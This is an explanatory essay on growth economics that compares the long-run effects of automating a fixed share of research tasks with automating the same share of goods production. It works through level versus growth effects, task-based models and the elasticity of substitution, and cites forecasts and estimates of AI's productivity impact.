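# Automating a fixed share of research tasks compared with the same share of goods production

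## Levels, growth rates and the models behind the comparison

Automation is the replacement of human labour by machines or software in particular tasks. Much of it happens in the production of goods and services. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, cite the combine harvester, which does the work of dozens of farm hands, and the software that took over most of the work of typists and travel agents. Machines also take over research tasks. The program AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, which biologists used to work out by experiment, and statistical packages do calculations that scientists once did by hand.

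Economists who study long-run growth have modelled the automation of both goods production and research. If machines take over a fifth of the tasks people now do and automation then stops, the effect on incomes a century later can depend on whether those tasks produced goods or ideas. Explaining why requires an equation for goods, an equation for ideas, and the distinction between a level and a growth rate.

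### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect leaves output permanently higher than it would have been, but output eventually returns to its old growth rate. A growth effect raises the long-run growth rate. Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, called the distinction fundamental to thinking about policy and complained that even sophisticated discussions confuse the two.

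Suppose an economy's output per person is 100 and grows by 2 percent a year, roughly the US rate over the past 150 years. One change could raise output by 10 percent overnight without affecting the growth rate, while another could raise the growth rate from 2 to 2.2 percent with no immediate effect on output.

| Year | No change | Level effect (+10%) | Growth effect (2% to 2.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
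| 0 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 134 | 124 |
| 50 | 269 | 296 | 297 |
| 100 | 724 | 797 | 881 |

The growth effect takes about 49 years to catch up with the level effect, which stays at 10 percent. After that, the gap widens forever.

Level effects and growth effects are hard to tell apart while they are under way, because level effects usually happen gradually. Lucas's example is removing an inefficiency that had reduced an economy's output by 5 percent. If the gain takes ten years to arrive, growth is half a percentage point higher for that decade and then returns to its earlier rate. Anyone who looked only at that decade could easily mistake the level effect for a growth effect.

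### Making goods

Economists commonly write the production of goods and services as

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is the number of workers, and A is technology, which covers everything that lets the same workers and machines produce more. The exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by one percent. In competitive markets it is also the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, leaving 1 − α for labour. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, put labour's share at around two thirds on average, with some decline in recent decades, so one third is a reasonable round number for α.

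Capital comes out of output. People save a fraction s of what they produce and turn it into new capital, while a fraction δ of the old capital wears out each year. The growth rate of capital is therefore

growth of K = s × (Y/K) − δ

This equation explains why output and capital end up growing at the same rate, a pattern economists call a balanced growth path. If output grows faster than capital, Y/K rises, so there is more saving per unit of existing capital and capital growth speeds up. The reverse happens if capital grows faster than output. Growth rates settle only when Y/K is constant, which means output and capital are growing at the same rate.

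Now the growth rate of output follows in two lines. Write g_A for the growth rate of technology and n for the growth rate of the population, and let workers be a constant fraction of the population. From the production equation,

growth of Y = g_A + α × (growth of K) + (1 − α) × n

Setting the growth rate of K equal to that of Y and solving gives output growth of n + g_A/(1 − α). Subtracting n shows that output per person grows at g_A/(1 − α). With α at one third, 1 percent annual growth in technology raises output per person by 1.5 percent a year. The extra half a percentage point comes from capital. Better technology raises output, some of the extra output becomes new machines, and those machines raise output again, in ever smaller rounds.

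For the United States between 1909 and 1957, Lucas cites growth of 2.9 percent a year in output and 2.4 percent in capital, whereas the model has both growing at the same rate. He considered this half-point gap large, but added that the statistics may understate improvements in the quality of capital by enough to explain all of it. With his US numbers, an economy closes half of its distance to the balanced path in about eleven years, so the long run is several decades away even before accounting for any slow process in research.

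The growth rate g_A/(1 − α) does not depend on the saving rate s. If an economy raises its saving from 20 to 24 percent of output, with α at one third, the result is a level effect: output per person ends up a little under 10 percent higher and then grows as fast as before. Lucas recalls that economists were startled by this result when Robert Solow derived it in 1956.

### Making ideas

So far technology improves for no stated reason. The second equation supplies the reason, which is that people do research:

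growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research input, for now the number of human researchers. The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more research is done at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If λ is below 1, some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the pace the same team can sustain. Many papers write φ for 1 − β, which changes only the arithmetic.

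A can appear in the goods equation without being divided by the number of workers because ideas do not get used up. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses the example of a spreadsheet program. Giving a million workers a computer each means building a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet code, which somebody has to write only once.

Suppose that people do all the research and that a fixed fraction of the population works as researchers. Then R grows at the population growth rate n. For technology to grow at a steady rate, the right-hand side of the idea equation has to stay constant. The term R^λ pushes it up at the rate λn, and the term A^(−β) drags it down at the rate β g_A. The two cancel when

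λ n = β g_A, so that g_A = (λ/β) × n = r·n

The ratio r = λ/β, called research returns here, is the long-run percentage rise in technology from one percent more research input. Technology growth tends to return to r·n. When it is faster than that, ideas get harder to find more quickly than the number of researchers rises, and progress slows. When it is slower, the reverse happens and progress speeds up.

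Combining this with the goods equation gives the baseline for everything that follows:

long-run growth of output per person = r·n/(1 − α)

Economists call this kind of growth semi-endogenous. Research inside the model produces the technology, but lasting growth needs research input that keeps growing, which with human researchers means a growing population. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, prove a more general version in which research also requires money; without that requirement, it reduces to the formula above. In their model, the saving rate, the efficiency of research and the fraction of workers who do research affect levels but not the long-run growth rate. They also find that if ideas get harder to find quickly enough and old knowledge becomes obsolete, the economy can keep swinging between high and low innovation without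 settling down. They describe the parameter values that produce these cycles as a stress test of the theory and do not claim that the values fit a real economy.

Jones reads the American data as roughly consistent with a β of 3 if λ is 1, so r is about one third, though estimates vary widely between technologies. If population grows by 1 percent a year and α is one third, output per person grows by 0.5 percent a year in the long run, a quarter of the 2 percent that Americans are used to. Jones explains the gap with a growth accounting in which population growth supplied only about 20 percent of US growth since 1950, and the rest came from more schooling, a better match of people to jobs and a rising fraction of people in research. None of those can rise forever, so on this view most of the growth of the past 70 years came from overlapping level effects.

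The same logic applies to a one-off increase in research. If r is one third, doubling the number of researchers eventually makes technology about 26 percent higher than it would have been. The growth rate jumps at first, then falls back to r·n.

These results require β to be above zero. With β = 0, which economists call fully endogenous growth, better technology no longer makes the next idea harder to find, and the idea equation reduces to a constant times R^λ. Doubling the number of researchers would then permanently multiply the growth rate by 2^λ, so the level effect becomes a growth effect. With a growing population, the growth rate would rise every year. The number of researchers in rich countries grew enormously in the twentieth century, but growth rates did not rise with it. *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995) used this evidence against the models of the time and modified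 one of them to fit it. Computer chips are the best-known example. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year from the early 1970s to the 2010s, but by the end it took 18 times as much research effort to keep up that pace.

### Tasks

Neither equation has any automation in it yet. The usual way to add it is to break production into tasks. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, analysed inventions that reduce the labour needed to produce something and raise the capital needed. The stripped-down version that growth economists now use appears in Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Output is a product of many tasks, each with its own exponent, and the exponents add up to one:

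Y = A × X₁^(α₁) × X₂^(α₂) × … × Xₙ^(αₙ)

Producing one unit of a task takes one unit of labour before the task is automated and one unit of capital afterwards.

Imagine fifteen tasks of equal weight, so that each exponent is 1/15. Machines do five of them and people do ten. If capital spreads evenly over its five tasks and labour over its ten, output is

Y = A × (K/5)^(5/15) × (L/10)^(10/15)

which is a constant times A K^(1/3) L^(2/3). This is the goods equation from before, with α equal to one third because machines do a third of the tasks. The exponent on capital, which looked like a fixed property of the technology, turns out to be the weight of the tasks that machines already perform.

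A task counts as automated here only when machines do it. In Zeira's model, a suitable machine may exist, but firms buy it only if wages are high enough to make it cheaper than labor.

Nakamura and Zeira list two of the model's known faults as an account of the last two centuries. It predicts that continued automation eventually drives labour's share of income to zero, and it allows no productivity growth beyond what capital accumulation explains. Both predictions conflict with the data. Aghion and colleagues credit Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo with one possible fix, in which people keep inventing new tasks for humans about as fast as machines take over the old ones. The first fault matters less here, because automating a limited share of tasks once leaves labour with a positive share of income.

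### How well one task stands in for another

Zeira's model multiplies the tasks together, which assumes a particular degree to which more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which buyers increase the quantity of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by one percent.

The product form corresponds to σ = 1, the Cobb-Douglas case. A household that always spends a tenth of its budget on eating out behaves this way. When restaurant prices halve, it eats out twice as often.

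When σ is below one, the tasks are gross complements. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* compares research of this kind to a class project in which every pupil has a part and nobody may leave until all the parts are finished, so one very fast pupil doesn't get the class home much earlier.

The value of σ makes a large difference once machines become very good at a task. Suppose two tasks have equal weight, and the output of one rises a hundredfold while the other stays fixed. With σ = 1, total output rises tenfold and would keep rising without limit as the first task improved. With σ = 0.5, total output almost doubles, and further improvement in the first task could never raise it beyond double its original level.

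Economists disagree on which value of σ to use. Jones and Tonetti set it below one, so that every task is essential. Nakamura and Zeira need it above one, because otherwise firms in their model would not take up newly invented tasks. If σ is above one in research, capital can replace researchers altogether, and Aghion and colleagues show that growth then explodes under fairly general conditions even if nobody automates anything. Many economists find this hard to accept, which is partly why most work on automated research keeps σ at one or below.

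### What "the same share" means

The automated share f is the fraction of the tasks people now do that machines take over in a one-time change. It is written f_Y for goods production and f_R for research. Continued automation, in which machines take over a further share of tasks every year, has different results.

The automated fraction is a share of the tasks that people still do, not of all tasks. In the example with fifteen tasks, an f_Y of one fifth moves two of the ten human tasks to machines. Machines then do seven of the fifteen, and the exponent on capital rises from 1/3 to 7/15. In general, it rises from α to α + f_Y(1 − α).

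Tasks also count by their weight in production, not their number. Research has no natural list of tasks. Clancy divides the scientific part into literature reviews, hypotheses, research design, data collection, analysis and writing up, but notes that each of these can be divided further. A fifth of research therefore means tasks whose exponents add up to a fifth of the human total, however finely the tasks are divided.

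In this comparison, displaced people stay in their sector, so factory workers move to the remaining goods tasks and researchers to the remaining research tasks. This separates the effect of automation from the effect of people changing sectors. The same share of tasks still covers far fewer jobs in research, because far fewer people work there than in the rest of the economy.

Forecasts built from these parts differ widely. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy that fully automates software research and 5 percent of the research in other fields. Within six years it reaches explosive growth, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising without limit. Jones and Tonetti let automation continue on its historical pattern and get a growth rate of only 2.5 percent by 2075. Because those simulations change many things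 at once, this section considers a simpler case in which machines take over the same fraction f of human tasks, in either goods production or research, and automation then stops. The question is whether this raises the long-run growth rate or only the level of output, and how much the answer depends on β and σ.

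## Automating a share of goods production

In the fifteen-task economy, setting f_Y to one fifth automates two of the ten tasks that humans perform. Those two tasks account for 2/15 of GDP, or about 13 percent.

Output rises at first because machines do the work more cheaply than people did. It rises further over the next few decades as the economy invests part of the extra income in more capital. After that, the growth rate either returns to its old value or settles at a higher one, depending on σ and on which tasks technology keeps improving.

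### The first gain

Suppose machines do the two tasks for 27 percent less than workers did. The economy then saves 27 percent of 13 percent of its costs, which is about 3.6 percent of GDP. In general:

rise in output ≈ GDP share of the automated tasks × cost saving in those tasks

A version of Hulten's theorem approximates the gain in total productivity by multiplying the automated tasks' share of spending by the cost savings on those tasks. The approximation works for modest savings. It is inaccurate when a task becomes vastly cheaper, because the task's share of spending then changes too.

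*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) used this formula to forecast how much AI would add to productivity over ten years. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) responded to an earlier version of that paper, using the same formula with different inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Exposed tasks where using AI is profitable | 23% | 50% |
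| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs in these tasks | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

The gains are 0.07 and 0.68 percentage points a year. The exposure figures differ because one study counted the tasks that a language model could speed up substantially, while the other looked at the abilities that jobs require. The 23 percent is Acemoglu's weakest input. It comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time, and Acemoglu keeps it fixed for a decade, which assumes that AI doesn't get cheaper. Aghion and Bunel let computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, in line with recent experience, which raises the figure to about 50 percent. Acemoglu averaged two experiments to estimate the cost saving, and Aghion and Bunel added a third, in which programmers became 56 percent more productive.

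Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI could add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth, depending on which studies they use. All the experiments used AI systems from 2023 or earlier, so the formula is more reliable than either estimate.

Both forecasts describe a level effect. Aghion and Bunel expect the extra growth to stop once the whole economy has adopted AI, and they compare AI with earlier technologies. In Europe, labour productivity grew by 1.8 percent a year before the First World War, 3.1 percent in 1921–1932, when factories were electrifying, and 1.4 percent in 1933–1938. In the United States, annual growth rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent during the computer boom of 1996–2007, then fell to 1.0 percent. The slow periods also followed the crashes of 1929 and 2008, so the end of each technology wave explains only part of the drop.

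The initial gain from automation can also be zero. Jones and Tonetti show that if machines improve gradually, firms switch to them when a machine costs the same as a worker. The switch then saves nothing, and the whole benefit comes later, if the machines keep improving.

### The extra capital

With σ = 1, the 3.6 percent gain in output grows to almost 7 percent as capital accumulates. At an unchanged saving rate, 3.6 percent more output eventually leads to 3.6 percent more capital. The exponent on capital is now 7/15, so that capital adds another 1.7 percent to output, which leads to more capital, and so on. The total gain is 3.6 percent divided by 1 − 7/15, or about 6.8 percent. Part of the additional gain comes from automation raising the exponent. With the old exponent of 1/3, the total would have been 5.4 percent.

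### Gross complements: human tasks set a ceiling

When technology improves every task at the rate g_A, output in the human tasks grows only because of better technology. Output in the machine tasks grows faster because the economy also keeps adding machines. If σ is below one, the human tasks end up limiting total output.

The limit is easy to calculate when σ is 0.5. Output is then proportional to 1 divided by the sum of 1/x over all tasks, where x is the amount done of each task. Once machines are abundant, 1/x is close to zero for the tasks they do, so output depends almost entirely on the tasks people do.

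Put 100 workers on ten tasks, ten to each. The sum is 10 × 1/10 = 1. After automation, the same 100 workers cover eight tasks with 12.5 people on each, and the sum is 8 × 1/12.5 = 0.64. Output is higher by a factor of 1/0.64, or 1.56. For any σ below one, the ceiling on the gain is

(1 − f_Y)^(−1/(1−σ))

Output rises by a factor of 1.56 because two tasks stop being scarce and the people who used to do them move to the remaining eight. If those people could not move, the sum would be 8 × 1/10 = 0.8, and output would rise by a factor of only 1.25. Jones and Tonetti use the version in which workers cannot move, where the exponent is −σ/(1−σ), to estimate the effect of AI doing all cognitive work with infinite productivity. They put such work at a third of GDP. With σ = 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth.

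The ceiling for an automated fifth depends heavily on σ:

| σ | Displaced workers move to other tasks | Displaced workers do not move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 2.44 | 1.95 |
| 0.9 | 9.31 | 7.45 |

The economy gets close to these numbers only when machines are plentiful. Until then the gain is smaller, because automation spreads the existing capital over more tasks. Aghion and colleagues point out that when σ is below one, automation acts like having more productive labour but less capital. Automation then raises output only if each automated task gets more capital than each human task gets labour.

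Automating a fixed share of goods production affects only the level of output per person. Output per person grows at g_A in the long run both before and after the change, however many tasks machines do, as long as people still do some. Capital's share of income shrinks towards zero with or without the change, because as machines become abundant, their price falls faster than firms' use of them grows.

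Jones and Tonetti estimated how productivity would have developed if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used. They found that at least 87 percent of productivity growth in the private business sector between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. This suggests that the growth from a single batch of automation fades, and that past growth depended on continually automating new tasks. The 87 percent figure is uncertain. It relies on ChatGPT's estimates of how fast firms automated, and if the true rate was half as high, the evidence would no longer establish that machines improved much faster than people. The lost growth also falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 instead of 0.3.

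### Cobb-Douglas: which tasks keep improving

At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, and the long-run result depends on where technical progress takes place.

Suppose first that technology improves only human work. The goods equation becomes

Y = K^α (A L)^(1−α)

with A attached to labour alone. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe the standard result for this kind of progress: output, capital and A × L all end up growing at the same rate. Output per person therefore grows at g_A, and α drops out. If g_A is 2 percent, the human tasks grow by 2 percent a year per person because people get better at them. The machine tasks also grow by 2 percent, because the number of machines per person grows with output. Moving two tasks from people to machines exchanges one source of 2 percent growth for another. What remains is the level effect of almost 7 percent.

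If technology improves every task, the original equation Y = A K^α L^(1−α) applies, and output per person grows at g_A/(1 − α). Automation now raises the growth rate. In the fifteen-task economy 1 − α falls from 10/15 to 8/15, so growth speeds up by a factor of 1.25. In general 1 − α becomes (1 − α)(1 − f_Y), and automation multiplies long-run growth by

1/(1 − f_Y)

Automating a fifth of the human tasks in goods production would eventually raise an economy's growth from 2 to 2.5 percent a year, and a century at the new rate would raise output by about 60 percent relative to its old path. Automating half the human tasks would double growth. In the semi-endogenous baseline, with r and α both at one third and population growing by 1 percent, automating a fifth raises growth of output per person from 0.5 to 0.625 percent. The technology growth rate r·n does not change, since people still do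 all the research, but the economy builds more capital on top of each improvement. Trammell and Korinek consider an extreme case where machines do everything except supply land, which keeps a 5 percent share of income. Capital's share rises from 33 to 95 percent, and steady growth rises by more than a factor of ten.

Automating a share of goods production has a growth effect only if progress continues in the tasks that machines have taken over. Suppose robots take over car welding in 2030. If only human work improves after that, a million dollars' worth of robots bought in 2050 welds as many cars as a million dollars' worth bought in 2030, after inflation. Factories still own more robots as the economy grows. If every task improves, the 2050 robots weld more cars for the money. That raises output, and part of the extra output buys more robots.

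Jones and Tonetti's growth accounting puts this in one line. Leaving out sources of progress that have nothing to do with particular tasks, productivity growth for the whole economy is

human progress + α × (machine progress − human progress)

When only human work improves, a higher α moves more of the economy into tasks where nothing improves, so productivity growth falls. Capital accumulation amplifies the remaining productivity growth more strongly, and the two effects cancel exactly. When people and machines improve equally fast, the difference in brackets is zero, so productivity growth stays the same and the stronger amplification raises output growth.

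Past growth data cannot show which case is right as long as α stays constant, because the two equations then differ only in how they measure A. With α at one third, for example, technology that improves everything by 1.33 percent a year produces the same output path as technology that improves only human work by 2 percent a year. The two cases predict different output only when α changes, as it does under automation.

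Evidence from individual tasks is better, and it favours continued progress in the automated ones. Aghion and colleagues trace farming from the plough to the tractor, the combine harvester and GPS guidance. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a college graduate without a computer inverts matrices much better today than in 1950. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises Acemoglu for setting this kind of progress aside. One of its examples is an algorithm that gives better search results on the same computing budget, which raises output without automating a new task. If machines improved and people did not, an automated fifth would raise a Cobb-Douglas economy's growth rate even more, by 75 percent, because growth would be proportional to α/(1 − α), which would rise from 0.5 to 0.875.

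### Why growth did not speed up before

Aghion and colleagues raise a serious objection to the growth effect. Firms have automated tasks since the Industrial Revolution, so if automation raises α, and a higher α raises growth, both the growth rate and capital's share of income should have climbed for two centuries. But both were fairly stable in the United States over most of the twentieth century. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two, At Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones, a coauthor of the chapter, on the longer record. Average US growth stayed at about 2 percent a year after 1870 despite the arrival of electric power, the internal combustion engine, semiconductors and the internet, some of which also automated parts of research.

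Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year from 1950 to 2023. Compounded over 73 years, that leaves people with about 29 percent of the tasks they did in 1950. If the automated tasks had average weight and no new tasks replaced them, the Cobb-Douglas formula with progress everywhere implies that long-run growth would have multiplied by about 3.5. Labour's share of income would have fallen from two thirds to about a fifth, but it was still 58 percent in 2023.

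One answer, from Acemoglu and Restrepo, is that new human tasks kept α, and therefore the growth rate, constant. Trammell and Korinek mention web development and data science as examples of new work that partly made up for automation. We could then learn little from history about automating a fifth of tasks with no new ones to replace them, and the growth formula would still hold, so this change would raise growth by a quarter. Jones and Tonetti see a difficulty with this answer, because if tasks are gross complements, adding another essential task can reduce output by holding up the others. They prefer to describe inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, such as tilling soil by hand, then with an ox, then with a tractor.

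The other answer is complementarity, which replaces the growth formula with the ceiling. With σ below one, automation raises capital's share of income, while the growing number of machines lowers it by making their output cheap. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The automated share approaches 100 percent, but growth settles at 2 percent and capital's share at about one third.

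That simulation matches the history only because automation is its sole form of progress. When Aghion and colleagues also let technology improve by 2 percent a year, and chose the pace of automation to keep capital's share constant, growth accelerated. They got closer to recent American experience by switching automation on and off in thirty-year spells, which produced a period of high capital share and slow growth. They judge this match to be at least superficial, but say too little is known about how automation responds to research to tell which pace is realistic. Complementarity can therefore explain why past automation did not raise growth, but only if automation ran at a particular pace. That pace does not matter if a fifth of tasks are automated once and no others follow. With σ below one, the growth rate then ends up at g_A.

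## Automating a share of research

Automating a fifth of goods production left technology growing at r·n a year, because people still did all the research. Automating a fifth of research changes the input that sets this rate.

Many forecasts of AI's effect on growth, including Acemoglu's, focus on goods production. Trammell and Korinek attribute this partly to history, since past machines mostly replaced low-skilled workers and researchers are highly skilled. They doubt that AI will follow this pattern, citing a study by Eloundou and colleagues in which, among eleven occupational groups, scientists and researchers were the most exposed to language models.

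### A one-time boost

Suppose software takes over a fifth of every researcher's work, keeping pace with the rest of the project but never improving. Each researcher now has 25 percent more time for the remaining tasks, so the same number of people do 1.25 times as much research. This factor, m, multiplies research input R once, and afterwards R grows with the population as before.

With λ = 1, technology at first grows 25 percent faster. If r is one third and the population grows by 1 percent a year, its growth rate rises from 0.33 to 0.42 percent a year. But faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Once technology is 7.7 percent ahead of its old path, a β of 3 makes new ideas 1.077³ = 1.25 times as hard to find, which cancels the boost. Growth then returns to 0.33 percent, and technology stays 7.7 percent ahead.

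The same reasoning works for any boost. The old growth rate returns when m^λ × (gain in A)^(−β) equals 1, so

long-run gain in technology = m^(λ/β) = m^r

With r at one third, doubling the level of technology takes an eightfold increase in research input, and a hundredfold increase in input multiplies technology by only 4.6.

Better research methods produce a larger gain in Le Van and colleagues' model because research also uses a share of output. Higher output then allows more research, which raises technology further.

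With β = 0 and a constant number of researchers, nothing would cancel the boost, and technology would grow 25 percent faster for good.

### Machines that accumulate

The software in this example does a fixed amount of work per researcher. Laboratories, however, buy more computers and sequencing machines as the economy gets richer. To include this, let machines do a share f_R of research tasks and set σ to one:

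R = K^(f_R) × L^(1−f_R)

Here L is the number of researchers and K is the machines used in research, which are a fixed fraction of all capital. If technology improves only human work in the goods equation, output, capital and A × L all grow at the same rate in the long run. When technology grows at rate g, output per person also grows at g, and the machines in research grow at n + g, while the number of researchers grows at n.

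Research input now grows at a weighted average of the two rates:

growth of R = f_R × (n + g) + (1 − f_R) × n = n + f_R × g

Technology grows r times as fast as research input, which gives g = r × (n + f_R × g). Solving for g:

g = r·n / (1 − r·f_R)

Before automation the rate was r·n, so automation multiplies long-run growth by 1/(1 − r·f_R).

The multiplier comes from a feedback loop. If technology improves by 1 percent, output rises by 1 percent, and over time so does the number of research machines. With a fifth of research tasks automated, research input rises by 0.2 percent, which at r = 1/3 eventually adds 0.067 percent to technology. The extra technology raises output again, and the repeated rounds add up to a multiplier of 1/(1 − 1/15), or about 1.07.

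This raises the growth rate only slightly. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, technology growth rises from 0.333 to 0.357 percent a year. After a century, the faster growth alone puts technology 2.4 percent ahead, less than a third of the level gain from the 1.25-fold boost. Automating half of research would raise the growth rate by 20 percent.

In these models, better ideas lead to more machines, because they raise output and the economy builds machines out of output. They do not lead to more scientists, because population growth does not respond to technology. Research input can therefore grow faster than the population. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* leads to the same formula when its goods sector uses no capital. Research there buys its supplies afresh each year and owns no lasting machines, but the formula still holds because the supplies are bought with output.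 Zou (2025), in *Semi-Endogenous Growth with Automation and A.I*, likewise ties the long-run growth of ideas to the growth of both human and machine research capacity.

Automating a fixed share of research only partly removes the population limit. If n is zero, the formula gives zero growth, because each round of the feedback is a fifteenth of the size of the one before and the process dies out. Machines amplify the growth that an expanding population provides. They can replace population growth only if r·f_R reaches 1, so that each round is at least as large as the last. Above 1, growth is explosive. With a fifth of research tasks automated, explosive growth would require an r above 5.

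The loop is stronger with the other goods equation, in which technology improves every task, because each improvement also leads to more capital in goods production. In the formula, r·f_R becomes r·f_R/(1 − α). With α at one third, automating a fifth of research raises growth of output per person by 11 percent, from 0.5 to 0.56 percent a year, instead of by 7 percent.

Trammell and Korinek work out the case in which machines do all the research and people are still essential in goods production. Setting f_R to 1 gives long-run growth of r·n/(1 − r). If r is one third, this raises the growth rate by only half, from n/3 to n/2. With a constant population, full automation of research would not sustain growth.

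Trammell and Korinek expect a much larger temporary effect. On one estimate, a human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers worldwide. That computing capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. By the m^r formula, each doubling of research input eventually raises technology by 26 percent. Trammell and Korinek add that a burst of faster research could lead sooner to machines that do every task in goods production, in which case the acceleration would last.

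### Three cases for σ

The formula for g assumes that σ is exactly one. Aghion and colleagues also consider research tasks that are harder or easier to replace with one another, and the long-run result differs in each case.

If σ is below one, automating a share of research raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. In a biology laboratory with automated gene sequencing, for example, people still choose the experiments and interpret the results. As the economy grows, the laboratory can afford more sequencing, and at first research input grows faster than the number of researchers. Later the laboratory has more data than its staff can use, and another machine adds almost nothing. Research input then grows only as fast as the number of researchers, so technology growth returns to r·n.

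The remaining effect is a boost of the kind described by m. With σ at 0.5, automating a fifth of research tasks can raise research input by at most a factor of 1.56, the same ceiling as in goods production. Raising this factor to the power r gives a technology gain of at most 16 percent.

If σ is above one, enough machine work can make up for any shortage of human work, so research input eventually grows as fast as the machines do. The long-run growth rate is therefore r·n/(1 − r) whether machines do a fifth of the tasks or all of them. The automated share affects only how soon the economy reaches that rate.

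The explosive growth that Aghion and colleagues derive for this case requires β below 1 in their equation for fully automated research. Trammell and Korinek give the general condition as β below λ, which means r above 1. If r is one third, a σ above one raises growth only from n/3 to n/2.

The table shows the long-run growth rate of technology after machines take over a fifth of research, all of which people did before. In every row, r is one third, population growth is 1 percent, and the growth rate of technology before automation is 0.33 percent.

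| σ in research | Long-run technology growth | Type of effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33% | Level, at most 16% |
| 1 | 0.36% | Growth |
| Above 1 | 0.50% | Growth |

With σ at one, growth can in principle explode even while people do much of the work. In one example from Aghion and colleagues, machines do half of goods production and half of research, and β is one half, so each round of feedback is larger than the last. With a β of 3, growth would stay steady, and the machines in research would raise its rate by half.

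Continued automation can raise growth even when σ is below one. Suppose σ is 0.5 and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human research tasks each year. Researchers then concentrate on fewer tasks each year, which has the same effect as adding another 2 percent to their number annually. Technology growth rises from 0.33 to 1 percent, and it would be 0.67 percent even if the number of researchers never changed. But Aghion and colleagues leave open whether automation at this steady pace would need a growing population. Once automation stops, growth falls back to r·n.

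### An estimate from computer vision

In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson tried to measure how much AI raises the weight of machines in research. *Research Policy* published the study in 2024 (Research Professional News, *AI can produce huge benefits in R&D efficiency, finds study*, 2024).

They start with a theorem for the case σ = 1. If a new research method raises the exponent on capital in the idea equation and lowers the exponent on scientists by no more than the same amount, technology and output grow permanently faster. Automating a share of tasks meets this condition because it lowers the exponent on scientists by exactly as much as it raises the exponent on capital. The theorem also requires r·f_R to stay below 1, so that growth remains steady. Their formula for the growth rate is r·n/(1 − r·f_R) in different symbols.

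The theorem does not establish that AI makes research more capital-intensive, so Besiroglu and colleagues looked for evidence in computer vision. They collected 151 deep-learning models for classifying images or locating objects in them, all published between 2012 and 2021, and used 136 in the main regression. For each model, they estimated how much computation its training used and how far it improved on the standard baselines of the time. To measure each team's skill, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict citations and journal rank from information about the authors.

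Across both tasks, 1 percent more computation was associated with 0.15 to 0.18 percent faster progress, and 1 percent more skill with 0.28 to 0.30 percent faster progress. These estimates imply that a laboratory in a competitive market would spend 34 to 37 percent of its budget on computing. Estimating the two tasks separately widens the range to 29 to 44 percent. American universities spent only about 6 percent of their science and engineering research budgets on equipment and software in 2020, so Besiroglu and colleagues call deep-learning research roughly five times as capital-intensive. The gap is smaller for physics and chemistry, where equipment accounts for 14 or 15 percent of the budget.

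They then asked what would happen if all research became as capital-intensive as computer vision. In their model, productivity would grow 2.1 to 2.4 percent a year, which is 1.7 to 2 times the American average of 1.2 percent from 1948 to 2021.

Two assumptions account for much of this increase. The first is that the exponent on scientists stays at 0.4 while the exponent on capital rises. This makes total research input more productive at the margin, whereas automation only moves tasks from people to machines. The regression estimate of the exponent on scientists is about 0.3. With the regression's estimates for both exponents and everything else unchanged, the formula gives growth of 1.2 to 1.5 percent, compared with about 0.9 percent for today's capital share. Growth still speeds up, but it does not double.

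The second assumption is that β is 0.5, which makes r about 0.85 before any change in research methods. If r were one third instead, raising the capital share of research from 6 percent to between 34 and 37 percent would speed up long-run growth by only 11 or 12 percent. The theorem holds for both values of r, but the size of the effect depends heavily on r.

Besiroglu and colleagues also checked whether σ is below one, since that would remove the growth effect. Their estimates cluster around one, and are slightly above it for image classification, where they had the most data. Computation in their sample varied more than ten-thousandfold, a wide range for such a test. But their method uses an approximation that is accurate only when σ is close to one, so it would be unreliable if scientists and computers were strong complements. The method also measures how well computing power replaces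 skill within a single project, which may be easier than replacing people across all of research.

Computer vision may be an unusually favourable field for machines. Researchers had millions of labelled pictures to train on, while a single protein structure can be slow and expensive to determine. If data and computing are complements, extra computers would achieve less in fields with little data. Besiroglu and colleagues reply that valuable fields will attract investment in sensors, simulations and synthetic data, and that deep learning uses similar techniques across many subjects. This is plausible, but they did not measure any other fields.

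Their sample may also overstate the role of computing, because it includes only models whose developers reported enough about the training, and those developers may tend to run larger projects and use their computers more efficiently. Counting only the final training run, and not the trial runs before it, understates that role. Removing a few models at random changed most of the estimates very little, so a handful of unusual projects did not produce the result.

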